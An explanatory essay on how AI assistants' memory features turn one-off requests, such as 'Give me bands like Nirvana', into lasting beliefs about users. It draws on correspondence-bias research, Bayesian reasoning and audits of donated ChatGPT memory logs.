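# How AI assistants turn one-off requests into lasting beliefs about their users

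## How assistants build profiles, and what correspondence bias is

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can keep information about a person after a conversation ends and use it in later ones. The user profile is everything an assistant keeps this way, whether as separate notes or as one written summary. A memory entry is a single statement in the profile. A profile saves people from explaining their job, diet or project in every new chat, but it can also be inaccurate. Dash, Wu and colleagues studied real ChatGPT memories in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026). In one case, a user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana."

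The entry may well be true, since most people who ask for bands like Nirvana probably do like Nirvana. But an uncle shopping for a birthday present could type the same words, and so could someone making a playlist for a friend's party. GPT-4o, which Dash and colleagues used to check entries against conversations, rated this one "weakly supported" because it rests on an assumption about why the person asked. The profile now records the request as a disposition, a lasting trait, taste or value that a person carries from one situation to another. It leaves out the situation of the request: its purpose, its occasion, its constraints and the person it is for.

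### From a message to a profile

A language model does not remember earlier conversations. It answers from its training and the text it is given, called the context, so anything it uses about a particular user must be in that text. Memory is the software that adds this information, in roughly five steps: selecting, wording, merging, retrieving and placing.

The first step is selecting what to remember, which is easy to follow in ChatGPT's original design because it leaves a trace in the logs. The model can call external tools, including one named "bio" in the logs that stores, updates and deletes memory entries. The model sends this tool a sentence, which becomes the entry, and the tool confirms that the stored context has changed. Dash and colleagues found the entries by searching for that confirmation and tracing back to the user message just before it. OpenAI's policy, as they summarise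 it, favours information that is useful across conversations, such as preferences and recurring tasks. It excludes short-lived and trivial facts, and also sensitive ones unless the user asks for them. This is a sensible rule for keeping notes, but a system that follows it faithfully could keep the taste expressed in a request, because it looks durable, and discard the occasion behind it, because that looks short-lived.

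The model next condenses what it selected into a short statement about the user, and its wording determines how much of the situation is kept. Another person in the same study asked for cheap meal suggestions "for more energy throughout their day", and the entry kept that purpose, recording that he "wants to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet". The Nirvana request stated no purpose, at least in the part that the researchers quote, and the model added that the user liked the band.

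The software then merges new material with old. It may add an entry, rewrite an existing one, or summarize many conversations. Dash and colleagues found that entries shared more words with a user's record when that record included memories from past conversations, and they suggest that earlier memories may influence later ones. If so, a mistaken entry could make the next mistake look better supported than it is.

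Retrieving means choosing which parts of the profile bear on a new question. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for relevant context in a user's history only when that is likely to improve the answer. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude searches old chats using retrieval-augmented generation. In this technique, software finds stored passages that match the request and adds them to what the model reads.

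The last step is to place that content in the model's context, where it can be much less detailed than what the user originally wrote. OpenAI noted in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, its first announcement of the feature, that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations". If an entry is added by itself, the model doesn't see the exchange that would explain it. ChatGPT can now draw on past chats as well, so that explanation is sometimes available if the retrieval step fetches it.

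An assistant writes a profile by selecting, wording and merging information, and applies it by retrieving entries and placing them. Errors can arise at either stage. A badly written entry may go unused for months. Even an accurate entry can make an answer worse if it is irrelevant to that answer.

### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in late 2026

Users explicitly ask for some of the entries in their profiles. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the examples "Remember that I don’t own a car" and "Always give me vegetarian recipes". In the recipe example, the user says "always" to state the preference's scope, meaning the situations in which it holds. The assistant adds other entries, like the one about Nirvana, without being asked, and has to guess their scope. Summarizing past chats requires more guessing, because the software has to work out what a whole series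 of conversations has in common.

Researchers who work from exported logs have to infer whether a user asked for a memory entry. Dash and colleagues searched the preceding message for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health information in ChatGPT logs and memory, used approximate string matching to catch commands that contained typing errors or mixed languages. Both methods count every other entry as unprompted, so they misclassify requests phrased in unusual words.

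ChatGPT has moved furthest from separate entries towards synthesis. Saved memories launched in April 2024 and depended on strong cues in the conversation, such as an instruction to remember a trip. A year later OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads across many chats and curates memories without an explicit request. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, introduced a version meant to serve as the whole memory system, whereas the earlier one had only supplemented the saved list. Some users can still switch back to that list. The newer system, which OpenAI calls improved memory, continually updates a broader summary and can also use custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. A single remark can affect a later answer. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a person who once said that they like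 Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch.

The June announcement also describes how OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT's memory carries useful facts forward, follows preferences and constraints, and stays current as time passes. The recall test rewards the model for using the relevant context correctly in its answer. These are reasonable goals, but none of the three tests measures whether a preference was a lasting one, so a system could do well on all of them and still recommend grunge to the uncle for years.

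Anthropic has gone the other way, from periodic summaries to saving individual topics during a conversation. Claude's older memory, which only a small number of organizations still have, condensed a user's chats into a synthesis that it refreshed every 24 hours and supplied to every new conversation outside a project. Anthropic says the current version saves topics either on Claude's own initiative or when the user says "remember this". It is on by default on personal plans. Claude does not store sensitive matters such as health, religion or politics unless the user opts in, a safeguard Anthropic also describes in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. The safeguard is valuable, but it may also leave out the reason for a request. If a parent asks for a week of very plain meals because a child is ill, Claude might save the request for plain meals but not the illness.

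Gemini builds a profile from the content of past chats, according to Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* (November 2026). Through Personal Intelligence, it can also draw on Gmail, YouTube, Search and other Google services. Google says that for each prompt, Gemini determines whether the user's instructions, past chats or connected apps could help with the answer. In November 2026, Google began showing users a Memory summary, which lists what Gemini has gathered about them under headings such as career and interests. Such headings leave no obvious place for things the user needed only once. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google officially supports the summary for adults in the United States on a paid plan.

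### Correspondence bias

Psychologists have studied a similar habit in people for more than half a century. They call it correspondence bias, the tendency to infer a matching disposition from behaviour that the situation alone could explain. The classic demonstration is Edward Jones and Victor Harris's *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967).

In one experiment, American students read a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly by another student, that argued either for or against Castro. Some were told that the writer had chosen the side, and others that an instructor had assigned it. Each reader then estimated what the writer really thought, on a scale from 10 (least favourable to Castro) to 70 (most favourable).

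When readers believed that the writer had chosen the side, they rated the writer of a pro-Castro essay at about 60 and the writer of an anti-Castro essay at about 17. When they believed that the instructor had assigned the side, the average ratings were about 44 and 23. Knowing about the assignment halved the gap, from roughly 42 points to 21, but did not eliminate it.

The remaining gap counts as an error because an assigned essay is weak evidence of its writer's views. A student who admires Castro and a student who detests him will both write a pro-Castro essay if the instructor demands it, so the essay should barely change a reader's estimate of the writer's views. The two averages should therefore be close together, near whatever readers assumed about students in general. However, a reluctant writer might produce a weaker essay, so a spirited one could be slight evidence of the writer's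 views even when the position was assigned. Readers may also have assumed that the researchers wouldn't give them an irrelevant essay. These points might justify a small gap, but probably not one half the size of the original.

The psychologist Lee Ross introduced the better-known term "fundamental attribution error" in 1977. It refers to a broader tendency to give situations too little weight and dispositions too much when explaining behaviour. Correspondence bias is only the inference from an act to a matching disposition, and a person can make that inference while fully aware of how strongly the situation influenced the act.

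The experiment is only partly analogous to what an assistant does. The request corresponds to the essay, the occasion to the instructor's order, and the memory entry to the estimate. But Jones and Harris told their readers about the assignment, whereas an assistant often knows nothing of the situation because the user never mentioned it. Guessing from incomplete information is a different failing from ignoring information one has, so a fair test for correspondence bias in an assistant needs conversations in which the user states the situation.

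### Five faults in a profile

An overgeneralized entry claims more lasting or wider truth than the conversation behind it supports. It is easy to confuse with other faults that look much the same in a settings menu. Suppose a user writes that a nephew who loves Nirvana turns sixteen on Saturday, and asks for records by similar bands. The profile could go wrong in any of these ways:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Example |
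|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralized entry | The entry turns one request into a lasting trait | "User collects grunge records" |
| Outdated fact | The entry was true once and no longer holds | "User needs a birthday present by Saturday", months later |
| Fact about someone else | The entry gives the user another person's trait | "User loves Nirvana" |
| Invented fact | Nothing in the conversation supports the entry | "User plays bass guitar" |
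| True fact in the wrong place | The entry is correct, but an answer uses it where it does not belong | The nephew's birthday turns up in advice about a tax form |

Here, "User loves Nirvana" is a fact about someone else, while the nearly identical entry in the real case has a different fault. Telling such faults apart requires the conversation, and sometimes more than that. Dash and colleagues print an entry giving a user's name, which looks invented because the judging model rated it as unsupported. The name may have come from a file that the user had uploaded and the judge could not see.

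Companies describe outdated facts more readily than other faults. OpenAI gives the example of a traveller who asks about dinner in Singapore and still gets Singapore restaurants after returning home. Its newer memory revises "You're going to Singapore in July" to say that the trip is over. Updating for the passage of time works for a trip because it has an end date, but it won't prompt a review of "User likes Nirvana", which has none.

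A fact about someone else can also enter a profile through fiction. One user in Dash and colleagues' data asked ChatGPT to give a named person a more interesting occupation than travel writer, apparently while inventing a character. ChatGPT stored an entry stating that the person was now creative director of a sustainable fashion brand. The entry uses the character's name, so it does no harm until a later step treats the character as the user.

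Over-personalization means applying profile content where it is irrelevant, unwelcome or harmful to the answer. It can happen even when the content is true, in which case correcting the profile would not help. For example, an assistant that has recorded that a user is vegetarian may suggest only grilled vegetables when the user asks for a barbecue menu for meat-eating guests.

Overgeneralized entries are harder to catch than most of these because part of each one comes from the conversation. The person did ask about the band, for example. In TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary*, a reviewer found that Gemini had confused his actual interests with experiments he had run on it. A check for invented content would have missed this error, because he had typed those prompts himself.

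The evidence therefore needs to show whether an assistant loses the situation behind a request, and if so, at which step and why. The user may never have stated the situation, in which case the fault is storing a guess as a fact. A selection rule may have dropped it as short-lived or sensitive. It may have disappeared when the model shortened a paragraph to a sentence, or when a merge turned three separate errands into a habit. The profile may have kept it, but retrieval may have returned the preference without the circumstances. Or the model may tend to explain requests by the user's disposition even when the situation is in plain view, as Jones and Harris's readers did, perhaps because it learned to from human writing. This last explanation is a hypothesis, and a profile full of overgeneralized entries would not confirm it, since each of the other causes could produce the same profile.

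## How much a few requests can reveal about a person

Every request is some evidence about the person who makes it. To judge whether an assistant reads too much into a few requests, it helps to know what a careful reader would conclude from them. Probability theory gives the rule for updating a belief, and personality psychology estimates how much a person varies from one occasion to the next.

### Three requests for the cheapest flight

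In the early 1970s, the social psychologist Harold Kelley set out the discounting principle, which holds that people give a possible cause less credit for an effect when another plausible cause is also present. An employee who praises the boss's speech to a friend probably liked it. If the employee praises it to the boss, the wish to please could explain the compliment just as well, so the compliment reveals less about what the employee thought. Kelley was describing how people reason, but the principle is also good advice, and people who show correspondence bias don't follow it far enough.

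Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much to discount. Suppose a user asks an assistant for the cheapest flight on three separate trips. Call people thrifty if they look for low prices whoever is paying, and suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.3 that this user is thrifty. When nothing limits the fare, thrifty people ask for the cheapest flight with probability 0.8 and other people with probability 0.3. (All of these figures are invented for the example.)

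The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The starting odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. A thrifty person is 0.8/0.3 times as likely as anyone else to make each request, so each request multiplies the odds by about 2.67:

odds after three requests = (0.3/0.7) × (0.8/0.3)³ ≈ 8.1

The estimated probability that the user is thrifty rises from 0.3 to 0.53 after the first request, 0.75 after the second and about 0.89 (odds of 8.1 to 1) after the third.

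Now suppose that all three were business trips and the employer pays only up to a low price cap. Thrifty people and everyone else then ask for the cheapest flight with the same probability, 0.95. Each request multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.95 = 1, so the probability that the user is thrifty stays at 0.3 however many requests there are. An assistant that ignores the cap reaches 0.89 after three requests and more than 0.999 after ten. Its error grows because it treats the effect of the employer's rule as new evidence of thrift each time.

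Most real constraints leave some room for choice. Under the cap, people who aren't thrifty might ask for the cheapest flight with probability 0.85, because a few would rather pay the difference themselves. Three requests for the cheapest flight then still carry a little information, raising the belief that the traveller is thrifty from 0.3 to 0.37.

An assistant that doesn't know about the cap can still allow for the possibility of one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a cap covers all three trips, and that caps are as common among thrifty people as among others. The same three requests then support a probability of only 0.56 that the user is thrifty. Even a 10% chance of a cap lowers the figure from 0.89 to 0.68. A small chance matters this much because a cap would explain all three requests so well that they are also evidence for the cap. In the 20% case, they raise its probability to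 55%. A profile writer can therefore be cautious without knowing the user's situation, as long as it considers the ordinary situations in which people who lack the trait would ask for the same thing.

Multiplying the odds three times is also valid only if each request is separate evidence. Three searches for flights to the same wedding are closer to one decision, and if the first search made the other two inevitable, the belief should stay at 0.53 after the first. An assistant that merges entries from several chats could easily count one errand three times.

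Situations can also make a request more informative. Kelley observed that people give a cause more credit when it produces an effect despite resistance. If the employer would pay for any seat on the plane and the user still asks for the cheapest, thrift is a much better explanation. Suppose thrifty people do this with probability 0.6 and others with probability 0.05. One such request then raises the belief that the user is thrifty from 0.3 to 0.84, almost as far as three requests with no employer involved.

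### How much people vary from one occasion to the next

The flight example depends on invented probabilities. Psychologists long argued about how much real behaviour reveals about a person, in what is called the person-situation debate. Walter Mischel started it in 1968 with his book *Personality and Assessment*, which argued that measures of personality seldom correlate above about 0.3 with what people do in a particular situation. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variation in people's behaviour. If Mischel was right, circumstances and chance account for most of the rest.

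Later researchers distinguished traits, which are how a person behaves on average across occasions, from states, which are how the person behaves on one occasion. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both in ordinary online writing. Their dataset, Chameleon, contains 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 users. Each user's three posts come from different subreddits (topic communities), so one person might appear in discussions of relationships, depression and personal finance.

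The researchers scored every post on 26 psychological scales, which cover the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), values, motivation and attitudes to risk. One program compared the words of each post with dictionaries of emotional and social terms, and a second used GPT-4o to pick out revealing passages. GPT-4o, rather than the users, then answered the questionnaires for these scales as if it were the post's author, once from each program's output.

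To divide the variation in these scores, Harry and colleagues calculated the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = variance between persons / (variance between persons + variance within persons)

The ICC is the correlation to expect between the scores of two posts by the same person. It would be 1 if each user scored the same in all three posts but users differed from one another, and 0 if knowing who wrote a post didn't help predict its score. Across the 26 scales, it averaged 0.26 with the dictionary method, 0.28 with the GPT-4o method and 0.27 with the two combined. Harry and colleagues conclude that 72–74% of the variation is state and 26–28% is trait.

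### Problems with the Chameleon estimate

That 72–74% covers everything other than stable differences between people, including measurement error. If GPT-4o misreads one of a user's posts, the mistake looks like a change in the user. Harry and colleagues acknowledge in their equations that they estimate state and error together, but they report the total as state in their headline figure.

The error could be large. When both methods scored the same posts on the same scale, their scores correlated at an average of only 0.06. If both measured a person's neuroticism on the day, posts that scored high with one method should have tended to score high with the other. Harry and colleagues reply that whole profiles agree much better, with an average correlation of 0.71 across the 26 scales of a post. However, two methods can agree in this way without detecting anything specific to the individual.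 Most people score higher on benevolence than on gambling, for instance, and any two methods that reproduce this common pattern will give similar profiles for almost every post.

The share assigned to traits may be inflated too. The average of three posts still contains chance variation, and the researchers say in their limitations section that this makes their 26% "likely an upper bound". The inflation could be large, because averages of three random scores have one third the variance of single scores. If that third is treated as variance between people, the ICC formula gives (1/3) / (1/3 + 1), or 0.25, even when people don't differ at all. The combined method's 26 estimates all lie between 0.25 and 0.30.

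Harry and colleagues name a model whose standard version subtracts this chance variation, but their limitations section describes what happens without the subtraction. If they did not subtract it, an ICC of 0.27 would correspond to a true value of about 0.04. They argue that the close agreement among the 26 estimates rules out noise, but with 1,667 users, noise would also produce nearly the same estimate on every scale. They have released their data, so others can check.

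Harry and colleagues also sorted the posts into six psychological types and found that 94.7% of users appeared in at least two types and 50.7% in three. This, too, is weak evidence that people change with their surroundings, because if posts fell at random into six equally large groups, about 97% of users would appear in at least two and 56% in three.

The scores contain some information. Posts about personal finance scored higher on security and achievement than posts in a general discussion forum, and the direction was the same with both methods. People may care more about security when they discuss money, or GPT-4o may simply have detected the topic. Subtracting each community's average score barely changed the ICC, from 0.273 to 0.266. The researchers take this as evidence that each community's writing style doesn't explain their finding. It also suggests that differences between communities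 account for little of the variation within persons, which weakens the case that context drives that variation.

The shares could also be quite different in chat logs, because a Reddit post of at least 50 words in a depression forum is usually about its author, whereas someone asking an assistant for a packing list may reveal almost nothing.

Harry and colleagues also describe language models as "state-blind". They gave three models 127 questions, each with one of six psychological profiles or with none. Adding a profile changed the answers, but which profile they added made little difference. The prompts told the models to answer as the person described, so the experiment tested how they play a role rather than how they help a user. None of the models wrote a user profile, so the finding doesn't directly show whether assistants leave out users' situations when they write one.

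Chameleon therefore gives weak support to any exact figure, but other research makes its general conclusion more plausible. According to Harry and colleagues' literature review, the psychologist William Fleeson found that the Big Five traits in people's behaviour typically had ICCs between 0.20 and 0.40. An ICC of 0.27 is within that range, so it can still serve as a working assumption.

### What more observations add

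In 1979, Seymour Epstein answered Mischel by arguing that one act is a poor measure of a person for the same reason that one exam question is a poor measure of a student. When Epstein averaged people's behaviour and feelings over many days, the averages were far more stable than the records of single days.

Test designers have a formula for this gain, the Spearman-Brown formula. If r is the ICC for one observation, the reliability of an average of k observations is:

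reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Reliability here is the expected correlation between that average and another average of k observations of the same people. With r at 0.27, three observations give a reliability of 0.81/1.54, or about 0.53. The last column below instead shows how well the average would predict what people do on one new occasion.

| Observations | Reliability of the average | Correlation with one new occasion |
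|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.46 |

A reliability of 0.27 means that a single observation should move an estimate of someone's average only about a quarter of the way from the population average towards the observed value. After ten observations, the estimate can move almost four fifths of the way. Epstein's point holds, since an assistant that sees a person in many situations can learn a good deal about their averages. But if the true ICC in Chameleon is nearer 0.04, it would take ten posts to reach the reliability listed in the table for one.

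A single occasion remains hard to predict even with plenty of data. At an ICC of 0.27, the correlation in the last column can never exceed 0.52, because only 27% of the variation is between people and the rest is between occasions. Mischel and Epstein can therefore both be right, since traits predict averages well and single acts poorly. An assistant usually helps with one particular request, so what the user says about the current situation should often count for more than the profile.

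The formula also assumes that the observations are a fair sample of a person's situations. Ten flights booked under an employer's price cap don't meet this assumption, because they are reliable evidence of how the person books when that employer pays but little evidence of how they book holidays. Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later argued that a person's behaviour varies systematically across situations, and that this pattern is itself a stable part of personality. A traveller might always choose the cheapest seat for work and always pay extra for comfort on family trips. The note "User asks for the cheapest fare on work trips" would record half of that pattern correctly, while "User is thrifty" would wrongly extend it to family trips.

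### The case for recording dispositions

Borchers, Deininger and Pardos (2026) argue in *Toward Trait-Aware Learning Analytics* that educational software pays too little attention to students' traits and mostly adapts to what they are doing at the moment. They point out that conscientiousness predicts academic performance even after accounting for cognitive ability, and they want software to use such traits to support students over a whole degree. They also cite research on students who exploit a tutoring program to get answers without learning. In that research, the lesson explained the behaviour better than stable differences between students did. Traits therefore seem more useful for supporting students over the long term than for adapting to the next exercise.

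Traits could also make a profile shorter. A short description of someone's personality might help with questions no stored preference covers, such as what a person who avoids parties and small talk would like to do on Saturday. *PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea with the Big Five personality traits. Its dataset pairs 1,200 preferences with multiple-choice questions about what to recommend. In the main test, a model reads five preferences from other areas of life and must choose which of four options suits the user.

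Models chose the right answer much more often when all five preferences reflected the trait behind it. Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, was correct 63% of the time with matching preferences, 29% with preferences that reflected a mixture of traits, and 26% with no preferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, improved from 61.5% with mixed preferences to 99% with matching ones.

However, Zhao and colleagues had a language model generate the preferences and answers from the traits, so the experiment shows that models can use a link between personality and preference that was built into the data, but not how strong that link is in real people. The researchers also asked 15 people to take a personality test and judge examples that matched their strongest traits. These people approved of the intended answer 91% of the time. That figure would be more persuasive with a comparison group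 of people with the opposite traits, who might also have liked many of the same recommendations.

An assistant would also have to infer the traits itself. Gemma identified the right trait from stated preferences only 54.5% of the time. It identified high levels of traits such as openness perfectly, but its accuracy on low levels ranged from 0% to 40%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models less likely to describe users in unflattering ways. If so, a trait-based profile could describe someone who likes routine as someone who loves novelty. When Gemma had no trait labels, its accuracy was 43% with a search tool the researchers had trained to find preferences reflecting the same trait, and 30% with an ordinary one. A longer history did not make up for a lack of relevant evidence. When the researchers gave Gemini 25 mixed preferences instead of five, its accuracy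 fell slightly, from 61.5% to 59.5%.

The most direct evidence that interests last comes from social media. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tracked users' interests across more than a million interactions, such as likes, saves and skipped posts. They classified 1,554 "sustained" trajectories, each tracing one user's interest in one category. In 77%, the user kept returning to the category, which the researchers call reinforcement. Interest faded in 13%, grew in 8% and appeared only as a short burst in 1%. On these numbers, an assistant would usually be right to assume that an interest will last.

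The 77% is hard to interpret because Jiang and colleagues don't define "sustained." If a trajectory had to continue for some time to qualify, most passing interests were never counted, and that alone could explain the high share of lasting ones. The researchers also selected 200 users with enough history. Each user was synthetic, drawn from the pooled activity of about ten real people with overlapping interests, so one person's brief interest could appear to last longer because of other people's activity. The records also cover only 30 days, during which someone planning a wedding or renovating a kitchen could look like a lifelong enthusiast. And because social media feeds tend to show people more of what they have already watched, some of the repetition may come from the feed.

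The systems that Jiang and colleagues tested still sometimes treated temporary interests as current. When a question involved an expired preference, such as an interest in cruises after the user had finished planning, GPT-5.5 relied on the old preference 51.4% of the time with a memory that retrieves separate facts, and 25.7% of the time with a written summary of the user.

ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana" after a single request, but Jiang and colleagues were much more cautious when they built their own user profiles. They considered several interpretations of each action and kept only the interpretations that later actions supported. Under their scoring rule, a preference counted as long-term only after about 20 explicit actions, such as likes or saves, or about 100 implicit ones, such as watching a video to the end.

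## What audits of real memory stores show

ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana" on little evidence, but one entry doesn't show how often it does this. To find out, researchers need many real entries and the conversations that produced them. Companies don't publish these, so researchers ask users to donate their own. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and ChatGPT has an export feature.

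### 2,050 entries from 65 users

Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, used GDPR rights to collect the ChatGPT histories of 300 people between July 2025 and January 2026. They recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Half of the donors lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, France and Spain. About 70% used the free version of ChatGPT. Dash and colleagues used data from 80 of these donors, nearly three quarters of them men. Their audit therefore describes regular users who were willing to share their chats for a few dollars, and people with more to hide may have chosen not to take part.

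ChatGPT had written 2,050 entries about 65 of the 80 donors, in 1,058 conversations. Those conversations contained 22,971 messages from users, so about one message in eleven led to an entry. Only 84 entries (4%) followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "add to memory". Dash and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT wrote the other 96% without being asked. Their list of phrases also included "store" and "save", so a question about saving money may have counted as a request to remember something.

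The researchers labelled the entries with GPT-4o, which classified 52% of them as containing psychological content. Of these, 73% contained a desire, 16% an intention, 14% an emotion and 11% a belief, with some entries containing more than one. Almost every user with any entries had at least one that recorded a desire. Dash and colleagues argue that desires and intentions last longer than emotions and perceptions, and that ChatGPT therefore favours durable information, as OpenAI's policy says it should.

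However, they judged durability by the type of mental state and did not check how long each desire was likely to last. Their category of desires covers preferences, wishes, aspirations and goals, so it includes both a lifelong love of jazz and a wish to find a hotel for Saturday. Some emotions also last for years, such as the fear of failure in one of their examples. The labels would show the same large share of desires even if ChatGPT often rewrote passing wishes as lasting preferences.

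### Checking the entries against the conversations

Dash and colleagues compared each entry first with the message that triggered it, then with the whole conversation so far, and finally with the user's full history, including entries from earlier conversations.

One comparison counted shared words and found that, on average, 47% of an entry's words appeared in the triggering message, 63% in the conversation and 84% in the full history. The paper's headline claim that 84% of memories are "directly grounded" in what users said appears to come from this count, but Dash and colleagues plot the figure as an average proportion of words, not a share of entries. Shared words are also a weak test of meaning, since "User likes Nirvana" shares two of its three words with "My nephew likes Nirvana". Earlier entries tend to begin with "User", so including them in the comparison produces some matches automatically.

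GPT-4o then rated how well the context supported each entry. Given the full history, it rated 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers checked 50 entries and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time. The full history included earlier entries, so any mistaken ones also counted as support, but adding it raised the average rating only from 4.11 to 4.25 out of 5.

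These results are a reasonable basis for calling the entries largely faithful, and they should reassure anyone who worries that ChatGPT mostly makes things up about its users. They are much less informative about scope, as some of the published examples show:

| User's message | ChatGPT's entry | Rating | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Give me bands like Nirvana" | "User likes Nirvana." | Weakly supported | Who the music was for |
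| Asks for "cheap meal suggestions" to have more energy during the day | "wants to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet" | Logically inferred | Whether meals still need to be cheap |
| Asks what Schopenhauer meant by one sentence | The user is exploring Schopenhauer's concept of the subject | Logically inferred | Whether this was more than one question |
| Asks for help with questions to put to an employer at a job interview | The user is preparing for the interview | Paraphrased | When the interview takes place |
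| Mentions a change to the Senate's powers "in this model" | The user has made that change in their model | Directly stated | Whether the user is still working on the model |

Ratings of support don't measure how long an entry will stay true. The job-interview entry was rated high because it accurately paraphrases what the user said, but it will be out of date within weeks, while the low-rated Nirvana entry could stay true for life.

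### Faithful entries with the wrong scope

An entry is faithful if its content comes from what the user said, and correctly scoped if it applies that content only to the people, purposes and period that the conversation supports. Suppose a user writes, "I need cheap dinners this week because I just paid for a new boiler." The entry "User needs cheap dinner ideas" is faithful, and a judge could fairly call it a paraphrase. But it omits the time limit and the reason, so an assistant that relies on it may keep recommending cheap dinners after the week is over.

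In a real message from the same data, a woman described her weight, listed recent symptoms such as excessive hunger and burning feet, mentioned a high A1C (a measure of average blood sugar) and asked whether she might have diabetes. ChatGPT's entry repeated almost everything except the question, which was her reason for writing. It also recorded that she had "recently" experienced the symptoms, which will mislead a later reader unless the profile also keeps the date.

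Dash and colleagues had other language models imitate ChatGPT's memory, and two versions of the open model Qwen2.5 wrote different entries from one woman's message. One kept her concern about diabetes. The other took her comment that she wouldn't call herself obese, "rather just overweight", and wrote that she "prefers to be called overweight". It turned a passing remark into a preference even though it had the whole message. This is only one example, but it suggests that the choice of model, and how researchers prepare it, can change which parts of a user's situation are recorded.

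To test scope directly, people or a carefully checked model would need to read each entry beside its conversation. They would record whether the entry presents its content as lasting, then whether the user had mentioned a purpose, an occasion, a constraint, an end date or another person, and whether the entry kept it. They would need to mark broad preferences such as "I never eat meat" separately, to avoid penalizing ChatGPT for recording them correctly. They would also need to count the separate occasions that support each entry.

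The most useful result would be the share of entries that dropped a situation the user had stated, with entries from conversations where the user gave no situation counted separately. The test should also include some of the roughly 20,900 messages that led to no entry. If ChatGPT correctly ignored hundreds of requests about birthday presents and stored one as the user's own taste, a study of stored entries alone would include the mistake but not the correct decisions. Only the donors could say whether they actually like Nirvana. Karnam and colleagues surveyed them, but about their chatbot use and demographics.

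The existing ratings can't substitute for this test. GPT-4o judged 77% of the entries, about 1,580, to be stated or paraphrased, but any number of them could have the wrong scope. The 5% with weak support isn't an estimate of overgeneralization either, because an entry can lack support for many other reasons.

### Donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan

In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella examined a larger collection of 12,112 entries from 766 users. The users came from a panel that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited in four countries through Clickworker, another site for paid online tasks (*How People Use ChatGPT*, 2026). The donors were mostly young, with a median age of 25 in India and 24 in Pakistan. Recruitment ran from December 2025 to February 2026, according to *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which describes the panel as a convenience sample.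 Anyone who used ChatGPT and would share their history for pay could join, so the panel doesn't represent the four countries.

Garimella had GPT-5 label the entries, and about 65% contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works. Another 5.8% contained identifying information about other people, such as a child's name and age. These entries may be correct, because an entry can attribute a fact to the user's daughter rather than to the user.

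GPT-5 also labelled whether each entry was stated or inferred, and whether a user's entries contradicted one another. Both labels are relevant to overgeneralization, but Garimella reports no figures for either. He presents the analysis as a first pass that took a few hours and may not be fully correct.

Figures on contradictions would be especially useful, because some entries may conflict only because they don't say when they apply, as with the traveller who books the cheapest seat for work but pays for comfort on family trips. Figures on how many entries were stated or inferred would help less. The user in the boiler example did say they needed cheap dinners, so that entry would count as stated.

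*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* also has 766 users with memory entries, so it appears to use the same donors, and the two studies are probably not independent evidence. It used phrase matching and found that users had requested 4.6% of entries, compared with 0.6% under Garimella's labels. The estimate depends heavily on the method, but both studies found that users requested very few entries.

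The same study makes the strongest claim about lasting traits, that ChatGPT turns temporary symptoms into permanent features of a profile. It gives examples, such as an entry about a "persistent dry cough", but doesn't count how often this happens. To protect privacy, the researchers had a language model replace personal details in the examples, and they don't print the message behind each entry. A reader can't tell whether ChatGPT added the word "persistent" or the user had been coughing for months.

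Judging by some of the study's numbers, ChatGPT seems to have been fairly selective about what it stored. Symptoms and other physical states made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memory, where facts such as age and occupation were far more common. A rule against storing short-lived information would produce this pattern. Alternatively, ChatGPT may have rewritten some symptoms as lasting conditions, which would move them to a different category.

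The audit's judging model was instructed to assume that any symptom, drug or test result was the user's own unless the user explicitly said otherwise. A parent who typed "fever and a rash since last night, what should I do?" about a child would therefore count as the patient. If ChatGPT had made the same mistake when writing an entry, the audit couldn't have caught it.

### One user's summary

These studies all examine saved memories, the list of separate entries. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) published part of a different profile, the summary of past chats that ChatGPT began using for paying customers in April 2025. He obtained it in May by asking ChatGPT to print everything under certain headings word for word. A model can misquote its own context, so the text he published is good evidence of what the summary contained but may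 not be an exact copy.

According to the summary, Willison is sometimes playful but "always expects practical and actionable content underneath the playful tone". Past chats can't establish what he always expects, and an assistant that took the word literally would look for a practical purpose in a request that was only a joke. Willison had asked for plenty of silly things, including a highly dramatic pelican and a walrus with a Russian accent.

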